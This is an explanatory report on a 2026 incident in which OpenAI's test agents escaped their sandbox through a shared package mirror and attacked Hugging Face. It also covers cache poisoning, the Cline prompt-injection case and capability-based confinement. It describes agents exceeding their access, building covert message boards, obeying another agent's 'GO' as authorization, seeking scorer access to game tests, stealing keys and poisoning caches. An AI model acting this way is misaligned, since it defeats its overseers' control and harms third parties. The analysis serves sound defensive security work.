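In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, the package mirror that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without direct internet access. Agents had been using the mirror to leave messages for one another since May, which didn't require exploiting a software flaw.

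Most of the agents in the July attack were taking a hacking test, but like coding agents, they worked in a sandbox that depended on a shared package mirror.

### Two accounts of the incident

OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7–13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the board's activity that week.

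Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June, of the staff's decisions and of the events of 19 July comes from OpenAI alone. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review of the company's report, criticises it for including almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning.

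The outside investigators also had too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that took some time to catch. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

### The intended design

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Many tasks allowed no internet access. Agents got packages through Artifactory, and some tasks could also use WebCache, a service that gave centrally controlled access to web content.

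OpenAI meant most agents to work in isolation from one another. But many of them used the same Artifactory credential, and Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity. Even before any agents tried to communicate, an agent could see what others had fetched.

OpenAI was therefore trusting the mirror, in Lampson's sense, to hide each agent's requests from the others and to contact only package sources, but the mirror did neither.

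### Notes left with ordinary permissions

The first known file that an agent wrote to the mirror dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the material, but the attempt failed and left a file on the mirror.

On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the mirror found notes like this and began to add their own.

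OpenAI says the agents built this message board with the credential it had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. The board was a simple storage channel. The credential let agents write files that others could read, a permission that an agent doesn't need if it only installs packages.

OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It found rare cases in training where an agent without that tool left a note, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent found the note and inferred that other agents were present.

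### Borrowing the mirror's connection

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the mirror. Their containers still had no direct route to the internet, but the mirror had one. The agents used server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets someone make a server send requests they could not send themselves. They relied partly on information from the message board.

On the same day, agents on an unrelated task misused the web access that OpenAI had given them through WebCache. They found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access keys and used them to create a repository and run a small proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service. WebCache evidently let the agents write to outside sites as well as read from them.

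A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the mirror while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Starting with the shared credential, they exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens to exchange a forged token for a valid one with administrator rights. They then created a lasting user account and installed plugins that ran their commands on the mirror. Administrators can normally install plugins, so this step apparently needed no further flaw.

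### The alert on 27 June

The day after the agents gained administrator rights, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept network connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

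OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that a port sweep looks like normal behaviour in a hacking test. The agents kept their administrator rights for another week, until their heavy use of the mirror crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the full compromise while recovering from the crash.

A different internal team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". Staff had noticed the board twice by the end of June, but neither sighting led OpenAI to close it.

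### Why the July repair failed

OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July and started a rebuilt one early the next morning. It stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and restricted the types of request agents could make. The rebuild also erased the old messages as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

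OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The first runs in the outside investigators' data began about 21:00 UTC. Roughly three hours later, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt mirror, using a flaw OpenAI had not known about. By that evening, agents also had a new message board.

This time the agents wrote messages by creating directories in the mirror's cache, whose names other agents could list. OpenAI says these requests needed no login, so removing the shared credential did not prevent them. Wijk and colleagues add that the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to do this.

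Kemmerer's method would have directed attention to what one agent can change in the mirror and another can observe. Agents communicated through four such things: file contents, directory names, the property fields attached to cached items, and the names of invented web pages, which the mirror recorded when agents asked it to fetch them. The invented pages are the hardest case, because a mirror that stores new items on request will usually record something about the request.

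Anonymous access, which lets people use the mirror without logging in, probably made the mirror's flaws more dangerous. JFrog, Artifactory's developer, warned in release notes cited by ToolsLib (2026) that attackers could chain several of the flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog recommends against turning it on in production systems. OpenAI's timeline includes successful anonymous requests after the rebuild, so its mirror evidently allowed some anonymous access.

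Rebuilding the mirror also could not erase what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved in the July attack during the weeks when the first board and the internet route existed. During one of that model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A fresh sandbox does not meet Lampson's no-memory requirement if the model is still in training, because the model can carry lessons forward in its weights.

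### How much the board carried

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* reports that 1,206 agents used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most files were too long for one directory name, so agents split them up. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,161 files from that week in about 973,000 fragments, an average of nearly 190 per file.

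Nobody has published the board's data rate, but a rough estimate is possible. If each fragment carried 150 characters of data at 6 bits per character, the fragments would hold about 110 megabytes in total. Spread over five days, that is about 2,000 bits per second, or twenty times the rate the Orange Book classed as high. At that speed, a 256-bit key would take about an eighth of a second to send.

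Agents used the board to divide up work, claim tasks and veto one another's plans. Anyone could post under any name, so impersonation became a problem. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages to prove who had written them.

The board also exposed information about the test. Some agents left scripts in their containers that would post to the board when the automated scorer ran, after the agent had finished. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent could still send messages after its run ended because its code kept running in the container.

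These events bear on Schroeder de Witt's question of whether separate copies of a model can agree on a channel without arranging it first. The first request for help on the main board was a directory name with no explanation. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The investigators suggest that agents understood such terse messages because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Another group had started a separate board about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. But the agents made little effort to disguise their messages, so the board is not evidence that they could build a channel a careful observer would miss.

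Posts on the board also changed what agents did. The effect resembled prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents rather than an outside attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the post as authorization and continued.

### The attack on Hugging Face

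On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents combined those keys with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its production servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and cut off access on 13 July.

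When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of the mirror's cloud credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face about stolen keys it had found. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

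OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories in the mirror that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### The link to unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

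Some of these tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that models cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks with the intended vulnerability. Agents that got stuck looked for other software versions or for hints, which led them to the mirror. They were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

Many agents already had the answer because they had worked out how the test generated its answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have just submitted the answer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classifier's results closely.

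A coding agent can meet the same kind of dead end. If repairing the training test required a library version that the mirror could not supply, a persistent agent might probe the mirror for another way to get it. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, which should make such probing less common but cannot guarantee that it won't happen.

### How typical the agents were

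OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and the agents ran without the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products use. When OpenAI gave the model Codex's usual scaffold and instructions in preliminary experiments after the incident, its tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks may not be enough when many agents share a mirror. If 1,000 out of 40,000 runs would attack the infrastructure without safeguards, ten would still do so after that reduction. If one of those ten posted a working method where other agents could read it, many more could use it without having to discover it themselves.

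About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. Sol agents also posted on the message board, and one reproduced an attack that ran code on a Hugging Face server, so the prototype's training cannot explain all of the agents' behavior.

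### What the cache kept

The mirror stored packages and container images, which are the bundles of files from which containers start. From 9 July, an agent tried to swap the program it was supposed to attack for a version it controlled. It exploited a flaw in how the mirror checked where an image came from. The flaw let content from one source enter the cache under the name of a trusted image from another.

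Any later test that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version and run it. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any test fetched the agents' version. Wijk and colleagues describe agents trying to force their targets to reload, sometimes at the risk of failing their own tasks, but never saw this succeed. The agents apparently gained nothing from the substitution, but it meant the cache's contents could no longer be trusted.

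Secrets stored in the mirror's cache also persisted from one run to the next. On 13 July, agents exploited unsafe deserialization, a flaw in which a program runs code hidden in data it is loading. This let them copy the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key could make a valid administrator token. The agents left the encrypted key in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens.

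Six days later, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found these files and used them to regain administrator rights. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have stopped them, because they could make new tokens at any time. OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key, but it did not yet know that anyone had taken it. The same day, agents also took control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials.

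### Which steps needed a software flaw

| Step | Storage channel | Access the agents already had | New flaw in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, from May | Files | The shared credential | None |
| Internet access, 26 May | Notes that helped spread the method | Permission to send the mirror requests | Request forgery |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | Not needed | The shared credential | Faulty token check |
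| Running commands on the mirror, from late June | Notes with commands and results | The administrator rights just gained | None |
| New message board, 8 July | Mainly directory names | Requests that needed no login | None |
| Internet access again, 8 July | Not needed at first | Permission to send the mirror requests | Request forgery |
| Substituted image, from 9 July | The image cache | Permission to send the mirror requests | Faulty check on an image's source |
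| Theft of the signing key, 13 July | The package cache | Permission to send the mirror requests | Unsafe deserialization |
| Administrator rights again, 19 July | Files left in the cache | Permission to read the cache | None |

A mirror without these flaws would have kept the agents from using it to reach the internet or take administrator rights, but they could still have used it to exchange messages. Keeping each agent's activity separate would have prevented the message boards, though an agent working alone could still have exploited the flaws. The two problems were worse together because one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others.

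A company also cannot count on finding every flaw first. According to ToolsLib, JFrog's July update to a product that many companies use fixed eight vulnerabilities that OpenAI was credited with finding.

Stronger isolation of the agents' machines would not have closed the route through the mirror. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. When one of them then tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but they allowed it to contact the mirror, and it got out that way. After the incident, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in this environment and closed the route by removing the mirror, Artifactory, completely.

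## How can caches and other shared state be made safe to share?

OpenAI removed its package mirror after the July attack, but most companies would lose a lot by giving up their mirrors and caches. A cache stores the results of slow work so nobody has to repeat it. For example, the build tool Bazel breaks a build into small steps and can save each step's output on a shared server. When another engineer or machine needs the same step with the same inputs, Bazel downloads the saved output, which saves time and computing costs. This is safe only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs give the same output on any machine. A package mirror can also help a team keep using a version of a package after the public registry drops it.

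Sharing state creates two problems. One run can signal to another by changing something the other can observe, which threatens secrecy. One run can also corrupt something another trusts, which threatens integrity. The agents on OpenAI's mirror did both, signaling through their message boards and corrupting shared state with the substituted image. The common designs differ in which problem they solve.

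| Design | Can one run signal to another? | Can one run corrupt what another uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror or cache, filled by a trusted process | No, if runs can't influence what the process stores or deletes | Only by deceiving or taking over the trusted process |
| Separate write area for each run | Not through stored files, but possibly through a shared limit on space | No |
| Copy-on-write, where runs share a base and get a private copy of anything they change | Not through stored files, but possibly through timing | No |
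| Storage that names each file by a hash of its contents | Yes, if several runs can write | A run can't alter a stored file unnoticed, but it can add a bad one |
| Signed build records | Yes | Yes, but the record shows where a file came from |
| Deletion after each run | Yes, if the runs overlap | Yes, if the runs overlap |

### Two agents and one build cache

Suppose the company in the training-test example runs two agents on the same repository. Agent A has read a secret, and agent B can post on a public website. They share a build cache, where each entry's name depends on the inputs to a build step. When an agent needs the result of a step, it looks up the name. If the entry exists (a hit), the agent downloads it. If not (a miss), the agent runs the step itself and may save the result to the cache.

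If agents A and B share a cache that both can write to, B can infer from a hit that someone has already built exactly the same inputs. That could confirm a guess, such as which library version A is testing. If the agents agree on a build step in advance, A can also send B one bit by running it or not. A could send far more by writing a secret into an entry's contents. A could also corrupt B's work, because B will run whatever A saved under the name B looks up.

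If each agent reads the team's main cache but saves to its own area, A's builds no longer affect what B finds in the main cache. Branches in GitHub's cache work roughly this way, but they share a storage limit. Security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, unless the customer pays for more. Heavy use on one branch can therefore cause cache misses on another. A fixed allowance for each agent would close that channel, as with disk space on the GPU machine.

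The company could also let only a trusted service that builds reviewed code from the main branch write to the main cache. B would then learn from a cache hit only that the service has built those inputs, which B could have worked out from the branch's history.

This holds only if A can't influence what the builder stores, whereas A can influence what an ordinary package mirror stores. The builder should therefore work from reviewed code or a fixed schedule, and ignore requests from agents. It should also delete entries by age, because if it kept whatever agents had read recently, A could change which of B's lookups hit the cache just by reading.

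| Who can write | What a hit tells B | What a miss tells B |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, to one cache | Someone, possibly A, has built these inputs | Nobody has built them, or the entry is gone |
| Each agent, to its own area | B or the main cache already had the result | Neither has it, perhaps because A used up shared space |
| Only the trusted builder | The builder has built these inputs | The builder hasn't built them, or has deleted the result |

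Keeping the agents' caches separate may slow them down only a little. Suppose a full build takes 20 minutes and a typical fix affects a tenth of it. Each agent can restore the unaffected part from the main cache and spend two minutes building the rest. If A and B are working on different fixes, they would have to do that even if they shared a cache. Separation adds two minutes to B's build only when B needs exactly what A has already built.

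Bazel's documentation suggests that a team may want to let only its automated build system write to the cache. The cache server has to enforce this, because an agent that controls its own sandbox could change Bazel's client-side read-only setting. VirtusLab's *Setting Up a Shared Remote Cache* warns that this setting is not an access control.

### Private copies and clean starts

Copy-on-write avoids giving every run a full copy of the files it might change, but it can leave a faint timing channel. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) explains that a program can time its own write to shared memory to learn whether another program on the same computer holds the same data.

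Docker's clone mode, which gives the agent a private copy of the repository, has a similar effect on integrity. In the ordinary mode, the agent edits the developer's own folder, and Docker warns that the sandbox checks access by path. If a file in the folder is a hard link (a second name for a file that also appears elsewhere on the computer), the agent's edits change the file in both places.

Private areas can waste disk space when many runs save identical files. Storage services often use deduplication, which keeps only one copy of identical data, but this can bring the signalling problem back. If the service tells a user not to upload a file because it already has a copy, the user learns that somebody else stored it. *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) drew attention to this risk, and *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues,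 2017) studied the trade-off between leaking this information and saving space.

*CDStore* (2015) describes a way to keep most of the savings. The user's software skips only files that the same user has already uploaded. After the uploads, the server removes duplicates across users, so users don't see one another's hits. This uses more bandwidth. If ten agents each produce the same 500 megabytes of build output, they upload 5 gigabytes in total, but the server stores only 500 megabytes.

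Deleting everything a run leaves behind stops that run from affecting later ones. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a security standard for software builds, gives the example of a build that replaces a tool on the machine with a malicious version, which the next build then uses. Starting each build from a clean machine image prevents this. But deletion has to cover every place where a run can leave something. A Docker sandbox keeps installed packages across restarts until the user deletes the sandbox, and a clean machine doesn't help if the next build restores a corrupted cache.

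Cleaning up a shared cache after an attack can also take a lot of work. Bazel's documentation says an operator can't tell which stored output belongs to which build, so the operator has to delete either the whole cache or old outputs. The team then has to rebuild any deleted outputs it still needs.

### What a content hash proves

A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short value. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same value. Content-addressed storage uses the hash as the file's name. A reader who asks for the file named *h* and receives *f* can check that H(*f*) = *h*. The check fails if anyone has altered the file.

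A hash check can reveal that a file has changed since its hash was recorded, but it can't show that the first person to store the file was honest. Many projects keep a lock file that records the hash of each package they use. If someone later replaces a package, its hash will no longer match the one in the lock file. But if the package was already malicious when the project recorded its hash, the malicious version will keep passing the check.

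A build cache also needs something that content addressing can't provide. An agent looking for a compiled file doesn't know the file's hash, because it hasn't built the file yet. It knows only the inputs, *x*. Bazel therefore keeps a second table, the action cache, which maps H(*x*) to the hash of the output. The agent is relying on the claim that

*f* = build(*x*),

and a hash can't confirm that without running the build. As Scott, in *Bazel remote caching*, points out, someone who can write to the action cache can make it point to the wrong file. The wrong file has a correct hash of its own, so every hash check passes.

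A cache entry's name can also point to the wrong result by accident. Bazel doesn't track tools installed outside the project, so two engineers with different compilers may share outputs they shouldn't. The build-tool maker Nx examined several widely used open-source projects and found many cases where editing a file the build uses left the entry's name unchanged. A later build could then restore output made from a different version of the file.

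Recording the inputs more carefully would fix these accidents but wouldn't stop an attacker. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* explains that hashing the inputs doesn't control what happens inside the build tool, so a malicious build can save a bad output under the correct name.

Scott's remedy is to run every build step on a remote service and let only that service write to the action cache. Ordinary users can still upload files to the content-addressed store, because the server and Bazel both check the hashes. Engineers' machines can no longer share results they produce locally, so the company has to change how it runs builds. The service also has to stop the code it runs from writing directly to the action cache.

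### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude sorted and answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

The workflow had few explicit permissions. It could read the repository and write to issues. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the workflow ran on the default branch and so shared a cache with the nightly release workflow. GitHub gave workflows access to the cache even if they didn't use it, which is another example of ambient authority. The release workflow restored packages from the cache and held the tokens for publishing Cline. Someone who hijacked the issue-sorting agent could therefore reach those tokens by corrupting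 the cache.

Two safeguards gave less protection than they seemed to. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but once GitHub deletes an entry to save space, another run can reuse its name. In November 2025, GitHub began deleting entries as soon as a cache exceeded its limit, instead of every 24 hours. Khan says this made cache poisoning much easier. Cline had separate tokens for nightly releases, but these could publish production releases too, because the two extension marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, and Cline used the same package for both kinds of release on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

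Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked every time. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply despite several more attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped using caches in the workflows that publish releases and began replacing its tokens.

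Cline then deleted the wrong npm token. It checked npm's page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, with an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the package had about 90,000 downloads a week. If downloads were spread evenly, there would have been about 4,300 in those eight hours.

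Cline called the change benign because the rest of the package was identical to the previous release, but someone with the same token could have published a much more harmful change.

The public evidence doesn't establish how the token was stolen. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release runs failed in a way that matched traces of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held valid Cline credentials. Both facts fit theft through the cache, but Khan couldn't confirm that the attacker had entered through the issue-sorting agent.

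### How GitHub changed its cache

The weakness was well known by then. Khan (2024) had shown in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* that an attacker could use a poisoned cache to move from one workflow to another. At that time, a run's cache token kept working for six hours, even after the job had finished. Khan recounts in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that GitHub at first considered this intentional, then stopped it in late 2024.

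The rule that GitHub introduced in June 2026 goes further by giving workflows that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the default branch's cache. Outsiders could trigger Cline's issue-sorting workflow, which used that cache, so the rule would have prevented it from writing to the cache that the release workflow used.

Workflows that start on a schedule, or when someone pushes code, can still write to the default branch's cache. If a company schedules a coding agent to read new issues every night, an outsider can't start the agent but can write text that it will read. GitHub's rule depends only on who can trigger the workflow, so the company itself would have to keep the agent's workflow away from the default branch's cache.

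GitHub says the change makes caching worse for "a small set" of workflows but doesn't say how much time they lose. When GitHub refuses a write, the job logs a warning and continues. The affected workflows can still restore cached files, and a separate trusted workflow can save files for them. Khan recommends not using a cache for release builds and estimates that this adds a few minutes of build time.

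### Signed records of a corrupted build

Cline now publishes to npm without a long-lived token, because the build service confirms the workflow's identity to npm. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) notes that this also records the package's origin. Such records are signed and typically name the repository, the workflow and the build service. The Hacker News (2026) quotes advice to also disable the old tokens and watch for packages that suddenly lack a record.

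Signed records help against a stolen token, but they don't show that the build was clean. On 11 May 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that no npm tokens were stolen. A workflow had run code from a stranger's pull request with the main repository's permissions, and that code corrupted the shared cache. The release workflow later restored the corrupted files, and code in them used the workflow's identity to publish the malicious versions.

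The malicious packages therefore had valid signatures and named the correct repository and workflow, so a user who checked both would have accepted them. SLSA (2026) explains that npm's records meet Level 2 of its standard, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another, so that no build can reach the key that signs the records or put false entries in a cache that another build uses. A service that met those rules would have blocked the route through the cache.

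Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. SLSA adds that the workflow runs that published the packages failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker would have avoided both the broken tests and the failed runs.

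TanStack emptied its caches, removed the unsafe workflow pattern and pinned the components its workflows use to exact versions. GitHub's read-only rule, announced about six weeks later, covers the kind of workflow trigger the attacker used.

An independent rebuild can directly test whether *f* = build(*x*), which a signature can't. A second party builds the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. If the build is reproducible, a difference reveals a problem. The rebuild takes as much computation as the cache was meant to save, so the company could do this more easily for releases than for every cache entry. Checking a random sample takes less computation, but rebuilding 5% of the entries would miss a single corrupted one 95% of the time.

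### Memory, instructions and skills

Coding agents also keep their own state. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, shared work folders, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. If a prompt injection gets into any of these, the agent loads the injection again every time it starts.

This state is harder to check than a build cache because there is no correct version to rebuild and compare. Suppose an agent reads a misleading comment and saves a note that the training test is unreliable and should be skipped. A hash can show that the note hasn't changed, but not that the agent was right to write it. A later agent that never saw the comment might then skip the test. Anthropic expects classifiers that check saved state at the start of a session to become more common, but a classifier could easily miss a note that sounds like ordinary engineering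 advice.

The company can limit the damage by controlling who can write to memory. It could delete an agent's notes at the end of any task in which the agent reads text from strangers, except for notes an engineer approves keeping. Giving each project separate memory also protects secrets. Otherwise, an agent could save a detail from the private repository and later repeat it while working on a public one.

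Instruction files in the repository can go through the same review as code if the agent works on a branch or a private copy. Reviewers should read the agent's settings files just as carefully, because those files can also run code.

Skills are reusable instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. Docker's local sandboxes can share a store of skills on the developer's computer, and Docker calls this "a narrow exception to cross-sandbox isolation". If one sandbox can write to the store, it can change what an agent in another sandbox later reads or runs. Giving the second sandbox read-only access doesn't prevent this, because it still loads the changed skill. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share the store as within one trust boundary.

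According to the main text of Docker's documentation, new sandboxes get read-only access by default, but the diagram description still gives them write access unless the user opts out. Existing sandboxes keep their old access until the user recreates them. A company that relies on the read-only default should check every sandbox that uses the store, since one with write access can affect the rest. It could then keep the master copy of its skills in a reviewed repository and let only a trusted process update the store.

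## What does capability-based design change?

Cline's issue-sorting agent could corrupt the release workflow's cache because GitHub gave workflows cache access whether or not they needed it. In a capability-based design, a program instead starts with no access and can use an object only after receiving a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it in stated ways.

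### Names that carry permission

*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's book on capability systems, traces the term "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn at MIT. Their 1965 paper, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, describes their design for an operating system for computers that many people use at once. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each job. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and states whether the job may read, write or run it. The job refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't name an object that isn't there. If it tries to use a missing entry, the system suspends the job and alerts the program that set up the list.

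Dennis and Van Horn proposed this design partly because they expected new code to be faulty and wanted programmers to be able to debug it without putting their other files at risk. A company has much the same reason to give a coding agent a short list of capabilities.

Most operating systems separate a file's name from the permission to use it. A program can name any file, and the system decides whether to open it by checking who is running the program. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

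Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but couldn't tell the system which it meant to use. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and refusing every name in the folder would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two.

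With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied one for the debugging output. A user without permission to change the billing file would have had no capability for that file to supply.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority more precisely, as permission that a program exercises without selecting it. The compiler's access to the system folder was ambient, and so is a coding agent's access to most files on an engineer's computer. Suppose the agent reads a README with an instruction to save its test log to a path where the team's deployment settings are stored. The README's author can't change those settings, but the engineer can, and the agent runs with the engineer's permissions, so its command succeeds. If the agent held only a capability for one log file, it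 couldn't open the settings.

Capabilities don't prevent every such mistake. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control but can't stop all confused deputy attacks. If the agent needs to write to both the log and the settings, hostile text may still lead it to use the wrong capability.

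### Passing on less, and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on less access than you hold. In Dennis and Van Horn's system, no job can grant more access than it has, and a job that can read, write and run a program can let a subordinate job run it without reading or changing it.

Attenuation can fail if an object contains other capabilities. For example, a program with read-only access to a folder could still write to a file if the folder holds a capability for doing so. EROS, an experimental operating system built on capabilities, has "weak" capabilities to prevent this. According to University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), any capability a program obtains through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak too. Code repositories have no such protection. If a repository contains a working cloud key, an agent that can read the files can do whatever the key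 permits.

Revocation means withdrawing a grant. Dennis and Van Horn let the program in charge delete an entry from a subordinate's list, but that doesn't revoke any copies the subordinate may have passed on. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that dates from 1974. The company gives the agent a capability for a relay that forwards requests to the code host, rather than a capability for the code host itself. The company keeps a separate capability to switch off the relay, which disables the agent's capability and any copies the agent has given to other agents.

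Revoking a capability affects only future requests. It can stop an agent from reading a file again, but the agent may still have the contents in its conversation or in a copy on disk.

### Can capabilities confine a program?

In 1984, a researcher named Boebert argued that an unmodified capability system can't enforce a basic rule of military secrecy, that a program with access to secrets mustn't write to less secret storage. In Miller and colleagues' account, the argument involves a public file and two programs, only one of which may read secrets:

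1. The program without access to secrets holds a capability to write to the public file.
2. It stores a copy of that capability in the public file.
3. The program with access to secrets reads the public file, as the rules allow, and takes the capability.
4. It uses the capability to write secrets into the public file.

Later researchers cited this argument as proof that capability systems can't solve the confinement problem. Miller and colleagues reply that the argument holds only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems keep the two apart and require separate permission to copy a capability. If the public file can hold only data, the attack fails at the second step.

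They add that in such systems a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. If two groups of programs have no connection at the start, nothing they do can create one. A company could therefore check confinement by examining the initial connections, without predicting what the programs will do.

Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds where a capability is just a string of bits. API keys, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials are usually such strings, so a coding agent can write one into a cache entry or a commit, and anyone who reads it can use it. OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face keys this way by posting them to their message board.

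### What EROS checked, and what the proof covers

The customer in Lampson's problem needs to know what a program can reach before handing over any data. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains how EROS provides this information:

1. The developer obtains an empty constructor, a trusted part of the system that creates running copies of a program.
2. The developer adds the capabilities that each copy will start with, then seals the constructor so nobody can add more.
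3. The customer asks whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world beyond those the customer supplies.
4. If the answer is no, the customer can start a copy, supplying its memory, its processor time and any data it needs.

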